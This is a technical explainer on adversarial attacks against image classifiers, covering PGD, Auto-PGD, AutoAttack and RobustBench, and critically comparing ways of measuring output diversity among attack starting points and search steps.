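# Output diversity and the strength of adversarial attacks on classifiers

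## What are classifier outputs, and how does an attack search for an error?

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel the input. Researchers run these searches mainly to test the classifier, because an error close to an ordinary image shows that the classifier is fragile there. Since 2020, several designers of attacks have claimed that the search succeeds more often when it visits points where the classifier's outputs differ widely, not only points whose pixels differ.

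### Logits, probabilities and the Jacobian

An image classifier takes in pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and computes the logits 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9 for a picture of a cat. The probabilities are then 56%, 25% and 19%. Adding ten to every logit would not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten would keep the same prediction but raise the probability of cat above 99.9%.

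The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. It gives a linear approximation of the classifier near a point, so for a small change δ to the input, the new logits are roughly the old ones plus the Jacobian times δ. Suppose the cat picture has only two pixels, both at 0.5, and the approximation is exact. The cat row of the Jacobian is (−2, −1), the dog row is (2, 1) and the fox row is (−8, −8). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the fox logit by 0.08.

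### What the attacker may do

The attack must stay inside a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a distance ε of the original. Two distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used values of ε from earlier literature, chosen to be small enough that the true label should stay the same. They set ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

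An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. Attackers with black-box access see only the model's outputs, either the scores or just the predicted label, and many of them use a surrogate, a substitute model that they can fully inspect.

### Projected gradient descent

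The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. A natural choice is the margin loss, also called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, who introduced it as an attack objective:

L = (highest wrong-class logit) − (true-class logit)

The cat picture has a margin loss of 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and the attack has succeeded once the loss is above zero. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, refer to the wrong class with the highest logit as the CW target class (CTC). Here it is dog. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, write the ℓ∞ version of the PGD update as follows, with x₀ the starting point, y the true class and η the step size:

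xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y)) )

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by η in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. For ℓ2 attacks, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs.

The search starts at the original picture, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05. The gradient of the margin loss is the dog row minus the cat row, (4, 2). Both signs are positive, so the search brightens both pixels. The first three rows of the table follow the search, and the last row is a point it never visits.

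| Change to the two pixels | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| +0.05, +0.05 | 1.85 | 1.35 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| +0.10, +0.10 | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.70 | −0.20 |
| −0.10, −0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.50 | +0.20 |

A third step takes both pixels to +0.15, and the projection returns them to +0.10. The search is stuck at a local optimum with a loss of −0.20, where no small move inside the ball improves the loss. An error exists in the opposite corner, where the classifier labels the picture a fox, but PGD went the other way because dog scored higher than fox at the start. Even with this linear classifier, the margin loss has separate peaks because it switches from one wrong class to another, and a deep network can add many more.

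The usual remedy is a restart, which runs the attack again on the same image from a new starting point. Attackers commonly draw this point uniformly at random from the ball. In the toy example, about 36% of such points lie where fox scores higher than dog, and PGD finds the error from all of them. Five independent restarts would all miss it about 11% of the time.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because the gradient of its loss vanishes. Many attackers maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class. When p is near one, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Large logits alone can cause this, without making the model any harder to fool. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack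 Methods* (2020) measured the effect with Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small CIFAR-10 models. The attack always succeeded when its objective used the logits, but its success rate fell to 88.62% and 93.41% when the objective used the softmax outputs.

The step size also causes problems. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step tended to level off below the best attainable loss, whatever step they chose. They proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adds momentum and an automatic step size to PGD. With momentum, each move combines the new step (weight 0.75) with the previous displacement (weight 0.25). The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so that the early search ranges widely. At set checkpoints (steps 22, 41, 57, 70 etc. in a run of 100), the algorithm halves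 the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stalled since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far and searches more finely around it.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six settings of PGD on 43 models. With the margin loss, APGD beat the best of the six settings on 37 models. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss.

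AutoAttack is the package they built around APGD. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them finds an error:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes. Its untargeted form needs the full Jacobian at every step, which becomes too expensive with many classes.
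- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

"Diverse" in Croce and Hein's title refers to this mixture of methods, not to differences in logits across search points.

### Robust accuracy, and what a failed attack proves

The result of such a test is usually robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the search finds an error, often excluding images that the classifier already got wrong. A well-known CIFAR-10 model by Madry and colleagues labels 87.14% of clean test images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack succeeds on about 49% of the images that the model had labeled correctly.

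That model's robustness comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack the images during training and fit the model to the attacked versions. They choose the parameters that minimise the average of the *maximum* loss within each image's ball. Without this or a similar method, there is little robustness to measure. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

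Strictly, robust accuracy counts only images that no allowed change can make the classifier get wrong. Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so attacks are used to give an upper bound. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and check. But an image may still be vulnerable after an attack fails, because the attack is only one search, with one loss and one set of starting points.

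A model's measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. Against one defence by Pang and colleagues, APGD left a robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original papers for all but one of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack also misses some errors. For the k-Winners-Take-All defence, its designers reported 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, which evaluators reached with one restart of APGD and thirty of Square Attack.

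The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by this kind of test. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the prediction, because these features often make gradient attacks fail without making the model much more robust. It lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved alongside AutoAttack's figure.

Both tools remain standard in 2026. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its type, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes AutoAttack as the tool RobustBench currently uses. New submissions to the ranking seem to have slowed, however. In April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board dated from 2024, and the top entry scored 73.71%.

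In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to match the strength of targeted APGD in the time an untargeted run takes. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted APGD with DLR took 276 seconds and left 68.23% robust accuracy, while the targeted version took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. Their hybrid, which changes loss partway through, reached 67.44% in 275 seconds. Differences between good attacks are now often this small, which is useful context when an attack designer reports a gain of half a point.

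### Could many restarts be one search?

How much does a restart buy? Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked at this with up to 100,000 random restarts of PGD. The runs ended at local maxima spread widely across the ball, yet the losses at those maxima were nearly the same. One can take this as reassurance that PGD gets about as high as there is to go. But AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 model by three points from the 47.04% previously reported, so there were errors left to find. (AutoAttack changed the loss, the step rule and the targets all at once, so this does not show that the starting points were to blame.)

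The toy example suggests that starting points can differ widely in their pixels but little in their logits. Suppose one start changes the two pixels by +0.08 and −0.05, and another changes them by −0.06 and +0.09. Each pixel differs by 0.14 between the two starts, in a ball 0.20 wide. The logits are 1.89, 1.31 and 0.66 for the first start, and 2.03, 1.17 and 0.66 for the second. Dog leads fox in both, and PGD takes both to the same dead end.

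In real networks too, restarts that differ in their pixels but produce similar outputs may repeat the same search. Tashiro and colleagues argued that random changes to the pixels can leave the logits almost unchanged, and proposed choosing starting points by their effect on the logits instead. The toy model favours this idea by construction, because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. In a deep network, two points with identical logits can have different gradients, and PGD may move them to different places, so the conjecture about restarts still needs testing.

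## How is output diversity measured?

The toy cat classifier shows that a measure of output diversity should detect differences in logits that pixel distance doesn't reflect. The two restarts that reached the same dead end were 0.20 apart in both pixels and logits (by straight-line distance). Two opposite corners of the ball are the point with both pixels brightened by 0.10 and the point with both darkened by 0.10, which is the fox error that PGD missed. These corners are 0.28 apart in pixels, 1.4 times as far as the restarts, but 3.31 apart in logits, about 17 times as far.

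Attack designers have measured output diversity in different ways. Tashiro and colleagues mainly used distances between logits. In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues defined it as the variation of the CTC (the leading wrong class) during an attack. Two points can have very different logits but the same CTC, so the claim that output diversity helps an attack is incomplete without the measure used.

"Output diversity" also has unrelated meanings. In work on ensembles, which combine several models, it often means how much the models disagree about the same input. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) use it for the effective fraction of the classes that a model's predictions cover.

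### Starting points and search points

Output diversity can be measured across the starting points of many restarts, before the attack begins, or across the search points of a single run. The order of the starting points does not matter, whereas each search point depends on the one before it.

An attack can have one kind of diversity without the other. Twenty restarts may begin with very different logits, yet each may go straight to the nearest local maximum of the loss with the same CTC throughout. A single run from a fixed point may still pass through several CTCs. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack named Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) that always begins its first run at the centre of the ball, so any diversity in that run has to come from the search.

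### Distance between logits

For n starting points x₁, …, xₙ and a classifier f, the mean pairwise distance between logits is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖, summed over all pairs i < j

Tashiro and colleagues generated ten starting points for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the distances between pairs of points for the same image (45 pairs per image). They did not specify the type of distance, so the examples here use straight-line distance. The average distance was 6.41 for their own method of choosing starting points, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), and 0.38 for uniformly random points.

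A value such as 6.41 means little on its own, because logits have no fixed zero and no fixed unit. The logits (4, 2, 1) and (9, 7, 6) are 8.66 apart, yet both give the probabilities 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, because the second set is the first with 5 added to every entry. Subtracting the mean from each set before comparing them would reduce this distance to zero, since both sets become (1.67, −0.33, −1.33).

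The scale of the logits is also arbitrary. If the true class comes first, the logits (3, 2.8, 0) and (3, 0, 2.8) are 3.96 apart and have different CTCs. Multiplying every logit by ten puts them 39.6 apart without changing any prediction. A developer could therefore raise D tenfold without making the classifier easier to attack. An ℓ∞ PGD attack with the margin loss would even visit the same points, rounding aside, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. D is therefore suitable for comparing two ways of choosing starting points on the same model, but not for comparing models. D also depends on the number of classes. If every logit moves up or down by 0.1, the distance is 0.32 with ten classes and 3.16 with 1,000.

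D also doesn't depend on the direction in which the logits differ. The logits (3, 2.8, 0) and (11, 2.8, 0) are 8 apart only because the classifier is much more confident in the true class at the second point. The margin loss there is −8.2 instead of −0.2, so the attack has to increase it by more to succeed. A set of starting points can therefore have a large D because some of them are very bad for the attack.

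The mean pairwise distance doesn't show how the outputs are grouped. Suppose the outputs from ten starting points form two tight groups of five, with the groups 9 apart in logit space. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have one output in each group and the other 20 have distances near 0, so the mean is about 5. Ten outputs that are all 5 apart have about the same mean, but they give the attack ten different outputs to start from rather than two.

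D also depends on how far the inputs have moved. For a similar comparison on ImageNet, Tashiro and colleagues first rescaled all the perturbations to the same length in pixel space. On CIFAR-10, they required only that the starting points lie in the same ball. ODI uses gradient signs, which push many pixels to the edge of their range, and two random corners of the ball are typically 1.7 times as far apart as two uniformly random points inside it. Part of ODI's advantage in logit distance may therefore come from larger pixel distances, though a factor of 1.7 is far too small to explain the gap between 0.38 and 6.41 by itself.

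### Distance between probabilities

One can compute the same average from the probability vectors instead, which solves the problem of added constants. Two probability vectors can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, which happens when the classifier is certain of one class at the first point and of a different class at the second.

The problem with this measure is that it shrinks when the classifier is confident. The probability vectors for the logits (3, 2.8, 0) and (3, 0, 2.8) are 0.58 apart. Multiplying the logits by ten reduces this distance to 0.17, although the logit distance grows tenfold. In general, if the classifier gives the true class a probability of at least q at both points, their probability vectors are at most √2(1 − q) apart. With q = 0.99, the limit is 0.014.

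A confident model can therefore have almost no diversity by this measure even when its logits vary enough to lead an attack toward different classes. For example, the logits (30, 10, 0) and (30, 0, 10) are 14.1 apart, and an attack using the margin loss would try to raise a different class's logit at each, but their probability vectors are less than 10⁻⁸ apart.

### Loss histograms and t-SNE maps

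Tashiro and colleagues also looked at the spread of the margin loss by generating 100 starting points with each method for one CIFAR-10 image and drawing a histogram of the losses. The losses of the random points clustered around −1.0, while those of the ODI points varied much more. They then drew the same histogram after 20 steps in total, which is useful because runs that start with different outputs can still finish in the same place.

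The spread of losses relates directly to the attack's goal. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it, although scaling them still does. But the margin loss reduces each vector of logits to one number. Points with logits (3, 2.8, 0) and (3, 0, 2.8) both have a loss of −0.2, so they fall in the same bar of the histogram, even though an attack would raise the logit of a different wrong class from each. As with logit distance, points where the classifier is unusually confident widen the spread.

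Their third check was a t-SNE map of the logits, in which the ODI points were more spread out than the random ones. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Such a map can reveal separate groups that an average would hide, but it is a poor guide to the size of the differences because t-SNE adjusts its length scale to the density around each point. It tends to enlarge tight groups and shrink loose ones, and multiplying all the logits by ten does not change its optimal arrangement. The map also gives no number to compare with attack success.

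### Counting wrong classes

Counting CTCs avoids the problem of units. Let c⁽ᵏ⁾ be the CTC at step k of a run with N steps. Yamamura and colleagues counted the distinct CTCs in the run:

#CTC = the number of different classes among c⁽¹⁾, c⁽²⁾, …, c⁽ᴺ⁾

In their 2022 paper, Yamamura and colleagues had counted switches instead, i.e. the number of times the CTC changed during the search:

switches = the number of steps k at which c⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ c⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

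Suppose the CTC over six steps is dog, dog, dog, fox, fox, fox. Then #CTC is 2 and there is one switch. If the sequence is dog, fox, dog, fox, dog, fox, #CTC is still 2 but there are five switches. The first search has moved from one wrong class to another, while the second may only be moving back and forth across a boundary where dog and fox have nearly equal scores. A high number of switches is therefore weaker evidence of a wide search than a high #CTC. However, #CTC counts a class the same whether it was the CTC for fifty steps or for one.

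The formula for #CTC starts at step 1, so it leaves out the starting point. A run that starts with dog as its CTC, moves to fox on the first step and stays there has a #CTC of 1, even though the attack changed its target.

The maximum #CTC is one less than the number of classes, or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Longer runs also have more chances to switch. A fair comparison between attacks needs the same classes and number of steps.

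An average can also hide how unevenly switches are spread across images. The 2022 paper reported an average of 2.14 switches per image for ACG, but the CTC changed on only 42.47% of the images, so those images averaged about five switches each. The group also compared the final CTCs of two attacks on the same image. This shows whether the attacks ended up pushing the image toward different wrong classes, but not how varied either search was during the attack.

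Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the CTC, and neither does multiplying them by a positive number. But the count also doesn't reflect the size of any difference between logits. The logits (3, 1.01, 1) and (3, 1, 1.01) are only 0.014 apart, yet they have different CTCs. Both wrong classes are about 2 below the true class, so swapping their order brings the attack no closer to an error.

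The table compares the measures on five pairs of points, with the true class first.

| Logits at the two points | Logit distance | Probability distance | Margin losses | CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) and (9, 7, 6) | 8.66 | 0 | −2, −2 | same |
| (3, 2.8, 0) and (3, 0, 2.8) | 3.96 | 0.58 | −0.2, −0.2 | different |
| (30, 28, 0) and (30, 0, 28) | 39.6 | 0.17 | −2, −2 | different |
| (3, 2.8, 0) and (11, 2.8, 0) | 8.00 | 0.64 | −0.2, −8.2 | same |
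| (3, 1.01, 1) and (3, 1, 1.01) | 0.014 | 0.002 | −1.99, −1.99 | different |

Logit distance and probability distance rank these pairs quite differently. Only one pair differs in margin loss, and the CTC stays the same in that pair.

### The Diversity Index

The 2022 paper also introduced the Diversity Index (DI), a number from 0 to 1 computed from the distances between search points in pixel space. DI measures the diversity of inputs, not outputs, so a high DI doesn't mean that the logits or the CTC varied.

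Yamamura and colleagues wanted something better than the distance between consecutive search points. A search can take long steps and still cover little ground if it jumps back and forth between the same two places. They therefore asked whether the search points form clusters. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the ten most recent search points.
2. Choose a threshold θ and draw a link between any two points whose straight-line distance is at most θ.
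3. Compute the global clustering coefficient C(θ) of the resulting graph, which is high when the neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other.
4. Repeat for every θ from 0 to M, the largest distance between any two points in the ball, and average 1 − C(θ):

DI = (1/M) ∫₀ᴹ (1 − C(θ)) dθ

If the search jumps between two tight groups of five points, each group is fully linked even at a small threshold θ. C is then 1 at almost every threshold and DI is close to 0. The average distance between the points would be large, so DI detects clustering that the average does not.

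The result depends on the exact meaning of the clustering coefficient, for which network science has two common definitions. One looks at connected triples, i.e. a point together with two of its neighbours, and takes the share of triples in which the two neighbours also have a link to each other. By this definition, the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with M = 4, have a DI of 0.25:

- For θ below 1, no point has a link, so there are no triples. The usual choice here is to set C to 1, since each point is trivially a complete cluster of its own.
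- For θ from 1 up to 2, the middle point has a link to each end, but the ends have no link to each other. C is 0.
- From θ = 2 upwards, every point has a link to every other, and C is 1.

So 1 − C equals 1 across a range of length 1, and dividing by M gives 0.25. If the middle point moves to 0.1, the range of θ in which both ends connect to it but not to each other shrinks to between 1.9 and 2, so the DI is 0.1/4 = 0.025. The index falls tenfold because two of the points now form a cluster.

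The appendix of the 2022 paper uses the other definition. For each point, it takes the share of possible links among the point's neighbours that exist, and C is the average of these shares over all points. Yamamura and colleagues gave the same formula in the slides for their conference talk. A point with fewer than two neighbours has no possible links among them, so its share is 0/0, and the appendix has no rule for this case.

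The paper contains hints in both directions. Its main text has C equal to 1 whenever the graph consists of separate, fully linked groups. A lone point or a linked pair is such a group, so this implies a share of 1 for the undefined cases. However, its discussion of examples describes DI as relatively large when no cluster has more than two members, which fits a share of 0. The choice matters a great deal:

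| Three points, with M = 4 | Share of triples | Average, undefined = 1 | Average, undefined = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 on a line | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.1 and 2 on a line | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| Corners of a triangle, all 2 apart | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the undefined shares count as 0, the DI of three points is the largest distance between them divided by M, whether or not two of them cluster. Counting the undefined shares as 1 preserves the tenfold drop between the first two rows, but the triangle then scores 0, the same as three copies of one point, even though its points are well spread out. This happens because all its links appear at the same threshold, so 1 − C is never above zero.

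### Random points in high dimensions

The triangle resembles the usual case in high dimensions, where random points are nearly equidistant. The squared distance between two random images is a sum of thousands of independent terms, one for each pixel value, so the fluctuations largely cancel out. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With ε = 8/255, the ball has a diameter M of about 3.48 if it lies entirely within the allowed range of pixel values. Two uniformly random points in it are about 1.42 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.015.

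Ten such points have almost no links for θ below 1.38 and almost all possible links for θ above 1.46. If undefined shares count as 1, their DI is about 0.01, so DI almost entirely misses their spread, even though independent random points are a natural example of a search without clusters. If undefined shares count as 0, their DI is about 0.41, which is their typical distance divided by M, so DI is then little more than a measure of average distance.

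Each point in a real search depends on the one before it, so the points are not independent random draws. A search that moves steadily in one direction produces both short and long distances, as the points 0, 1 and 2 do, and can have a clearly positive DI by any of the definitions. A difference in DI between two attacks may therefore reflect the shape of their paths as well as how much of the ball they explored.

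DI also depends on the size of the steps. Shrinking all the distances between search points to a tenth, with M unchanged, divides DI by ten under every convention. The points 0, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, have a DI of 0.025 by the triples definition, the same as 0, 0.1 and 2, even though the first set is evenly spaced and the second has a tight pair. APGD and ACG both halve their step size as they go, so DI should fall during a run whether or not the pattern of the search changes. Yamamura and colleagues interpreted the fall as a move from broad exploration to a finer local search. This fairly describes the effect of smaller steps, but the fall in DI adds little independent evidence for it.

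The index could be adapted to outputs, because the appendix extends it to any set of points with a bounded distance, and the distance between probability vectors is at most M = √2. It would then measure clustering in the outputs, but it would have the same weakness as probability distance on confident models. It would also still need a rule for points with fewer than two neighbours.

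## Why do random changes to an image barely change the outputs?

Tashiro and colleagues measured the average logit distance in two settings, and random changes to the pixels produced little variety in either. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had trained adversarially with ε = 8/255, the distance was 0.38 for uniformly random starts and 6.41 for ODI, about 17 times as large.

ODI is based on Output Diversified Sampling (ODS), which gives each logit a random weight between −1 and 1 and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the weighted sum of the logits fastest. If w is the vector of weights and J is the Jacobian, this direction is Jᵀw, rescaled to length one. ODI usually takes two such steps.

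Tashiro and colleagues also used two steps of ordinary PGD to make starting points, and the outputs at these points were only 0.43 apart. PGD follows a gradient too, so following a gradient isn't enough to produce varied outputs. The random weights matter because they move each starting point in a different direction.

The ImageNet measurement used a pre-trained ResNet50 as the target and a pre-trained VGG19 as the surrogate. Each of 100 images again received ten changes, all of equal length. The average distance between ResNet50's logits was 0.07 for Gaussian noise and 0.79 for ODS, about 11 times as large, even though the ODS directions came from VGG19's gradients.

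They linked this gap to the non-linearity of deep networks. But a purely linear classifier would show about the same gap, because an image has many more pixel values than a classifier has classes.

### Why random changes cancel out

If a logit's derivative is either +g or −g for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the logit increases it by 3,072gε. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, about half of the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so it typically moves by only √3072 ≈ 55 times gε. Both changes are the same size in pixel space, but the first moves the logit about 55 times as far. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the hallmark of adversarial noise: the effects of the pixels add up, whereas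 under random noise they cancel.

ODS works on all the logits at once, which makes the full comparison slightly more complicated. The following derivation is an illustration and does not come from Tashiro and colleagues. Suppose the classifier is exactly linear, with D pixel values and C classes, so that a change δ to the image changes the logits by Jδ. Let λ₁, …, λ_C be the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. These are the squares of the factors by which J stretches changes along its main directions, and their sum Σλ equals the sum of the squared entries of J.

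1. A random change of length r spreads its squared length evenly over the pixel values on average, so each gets r²/D. The mean squared change in the logits is then r²Σλ/D, and the typical change is r√(Σλ/D).
2. An ODS change of the same length is δ = r · Jᵀw / ‖Jᵀw‖, so the logits change by r · JJᵀw / ‖Jᵀw‖. The weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. The average of ‖JJᵀw‖² is therefore Σλ² times that variance, and the average of ‖Jᵀw‖² is Σλ times it. The typical change is about r√(Σλ²/Σλ).
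3. Dividing the second result by the first gives

ratio = √(D/k), where k = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For both noise and ODS, the distance between two independent changes is typically √2 times the size of one change. The ratio between ODS and noise is therefore the same for pairwise distances as for the sizes of single changes.

The number k measures how many directions in logit space the classifier responds to. If J stretches all C directions equally, k equals C. If one direction dominates, k is close to 1. Since k can never exceed C, the ratio is at least √(D/C). (Step 2 approximates the average of a fraction by a fraction of averages, but this minimum doesn't depend on the approximation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared ODS change is at least r² · wᵀJJᵀw / wᵀw, which averages r²Σλ/C.)

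J has only C rows, so only the part of a change that lies in a particular subspace of at most C dimensions affects the logits. An ODS change lies entirely in that subspace, while a random change has only about √(C/D) of its length there, which is at most 5.7% for a CIFAR-10 image and 8.2% for a typical ImageNet image.

The toy cat classifier has only two pixels and three logits, so a random change to the image usually changes the logits noticeably. Its k is about 1.01, and the ratio is only 1.4. This is why random restarts found the fox error so easily.

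The ratio can be high even when the outputs vary in only one direction. On ImageNet, the formula gives its largest ratio, 388, when k is 1, and every ODS change then moves the logits up or down the same line.

### Comparing the linear prediction with the measurements

ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet50 usually take 224×224 colour images, so D is 150,528. With C = 1,000, the smallest possible ratio is √150.5, or about 12.

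For CIFAR-10, ODI uses only the signs of the gradient, and the random starts come from the whole ℓ∞ ball. In a linear classifier, these signs are the same at every step, so two ODI steps of size ε push every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started. The image ends up at a corner of the ball, which is √3 times as far from the original image in Euclidean distance as a typical uniformly random point.

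Keeping only the signs makes a change of a given length less effective, because pixels with tiny derivatives move as far as pixels with large ones. If the gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, this multiplies the effect by √(2/π), or about 0.80. The ratio becomes

√3 · √(2/π) · √(D/k) = √(6D / (πk))

With D = 3,072 and k at its maximum of 10, this is about 24.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
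| Pixel values (D) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes (C) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average logit distance, random changes | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Average logit distance, ODI or ODS | 6.41 | 0.79 |
| Measured ratio | 17 | 11 |
| Smallest ratio for a linear classifier | 24 | 12 |

Both measured ratios are below the linear minimum. On ImageNet, rounding could explain the difference, since 0.07 could be anything from 0.065 to 0.075, which puts the measured ratio between 10.5 and 12.2. The linear calculation also assumes that the ODS directions come from the target. VGG19's Jacobian probably only partly matches ResNet50's, which would make the directions less effective. If the two Jacobians had nothing in common, ODS should do little better than noise, and Tashiro and colleagues did find that random networks were useless as surrogates.

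On CIFAR-10, the gradient may be less evenly spread over the pixels than the Gaussian assumption implies. For example, if a linear classifier used only half of the pixel values and had Gaussian derivatives for those, the minimum would fall from 24 to 17. Pixels that are already black or white can also move in only one direction, which the calculation doesn't account for. Curvature could reduce the ratio as well, if the logits respond less and less as ODI pushes them further. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

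The linear approximation seems reasonable in both settings. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that a network built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks were also much more linear around the data than ordinary ones. This helps justify the approximation for the CIFAR-10 measurement, where the logits moved a long way. ResNet50 had ordinary training, but its logits barely moved, since a distance of 0.79 over 1,000 logits is only about 0.025 per logit.

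High dimension alone therefore predicts a gap of roughly the size that Tashiro and colleagues measured. The gap isn't evidence of strong non-linearity, but it also doesn't prove that either network was close to linear.

PGD raised the average distance from 0.38 to 0.43. If the classifier were linear and all ten starts had the same CTC, PGD would change them all in the same direction, and the edge of the ball could only bring them closer together. Tashiro and colleagues didn't state the step size for this measurement, but with the 2/255 they used in other CIFAR-10 attacks, the average distance would fall to about 0.33. The gradients therefore probably differed somewhat between starts, either because the CTC differed or because the network wasn't linear. The increase is still small compared with ODI's 6.41.

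### Random noise and worst-case noise

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already reached a similar theoretical conclusion about labels. It analyzes how long a change must be to switch the classifier to another class. The shortest such change goes straight to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal logits. Only about 1/√D of a random change's length points in that direction. For a linear classifier, random noise must therefore be about √D times as long as the shortest change, or about 388 times for a 224×224 image.

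They also considered an attacker who looks for the shortest successful change within a random subspace of m dimensions. This change must be about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted change, so an attacker who can use only 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as long. This attacker is still far more effective than random noise, even though the subspace is chosen at random.

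Fawzi and colleagues proved that similar bounds hold for non-linear classifiers if the boundaries between pairs of classes curve little enough. They then tested the √(D/m) rule on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average required length was 1.04 times the prediction for VGG-19 on ImageNet and 1.10 times for LeNet, a small early network, on CIFAR-10. The average was at least as close to the prediction in every larger subspace they tested.

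The rule was accurate even though these were deep, non-linear networks with no special training for robustness, which suggests that their decision boundaries are nearly flat around ordinary images. Plots of two-dimensional slices supported this, showing sharp bends mainly where the boundaries of several classes met. However, 1% of an ImageNet image's dimensions is still about 1,500, so the test did not cover noise in a single random direction.

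Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, did test fully random noise, including uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball like the one that PGD restarts use. They measured how large the ball must be before 1.5% of the points in it change the label. For a linear two-class classifier with weights w, this size is proportional to the worst-case distance times

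‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

i.e. the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For randomly chosen weights, this factor approaches √(2D/π), which is also the source of the √(2/π) in the CIFAR-10 calculation. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the factor is 1 and random noise is about as dangerous as worst-case noise, however large the image is. High dimension helps against noise only if the classifier spreads its weights over many pixels.

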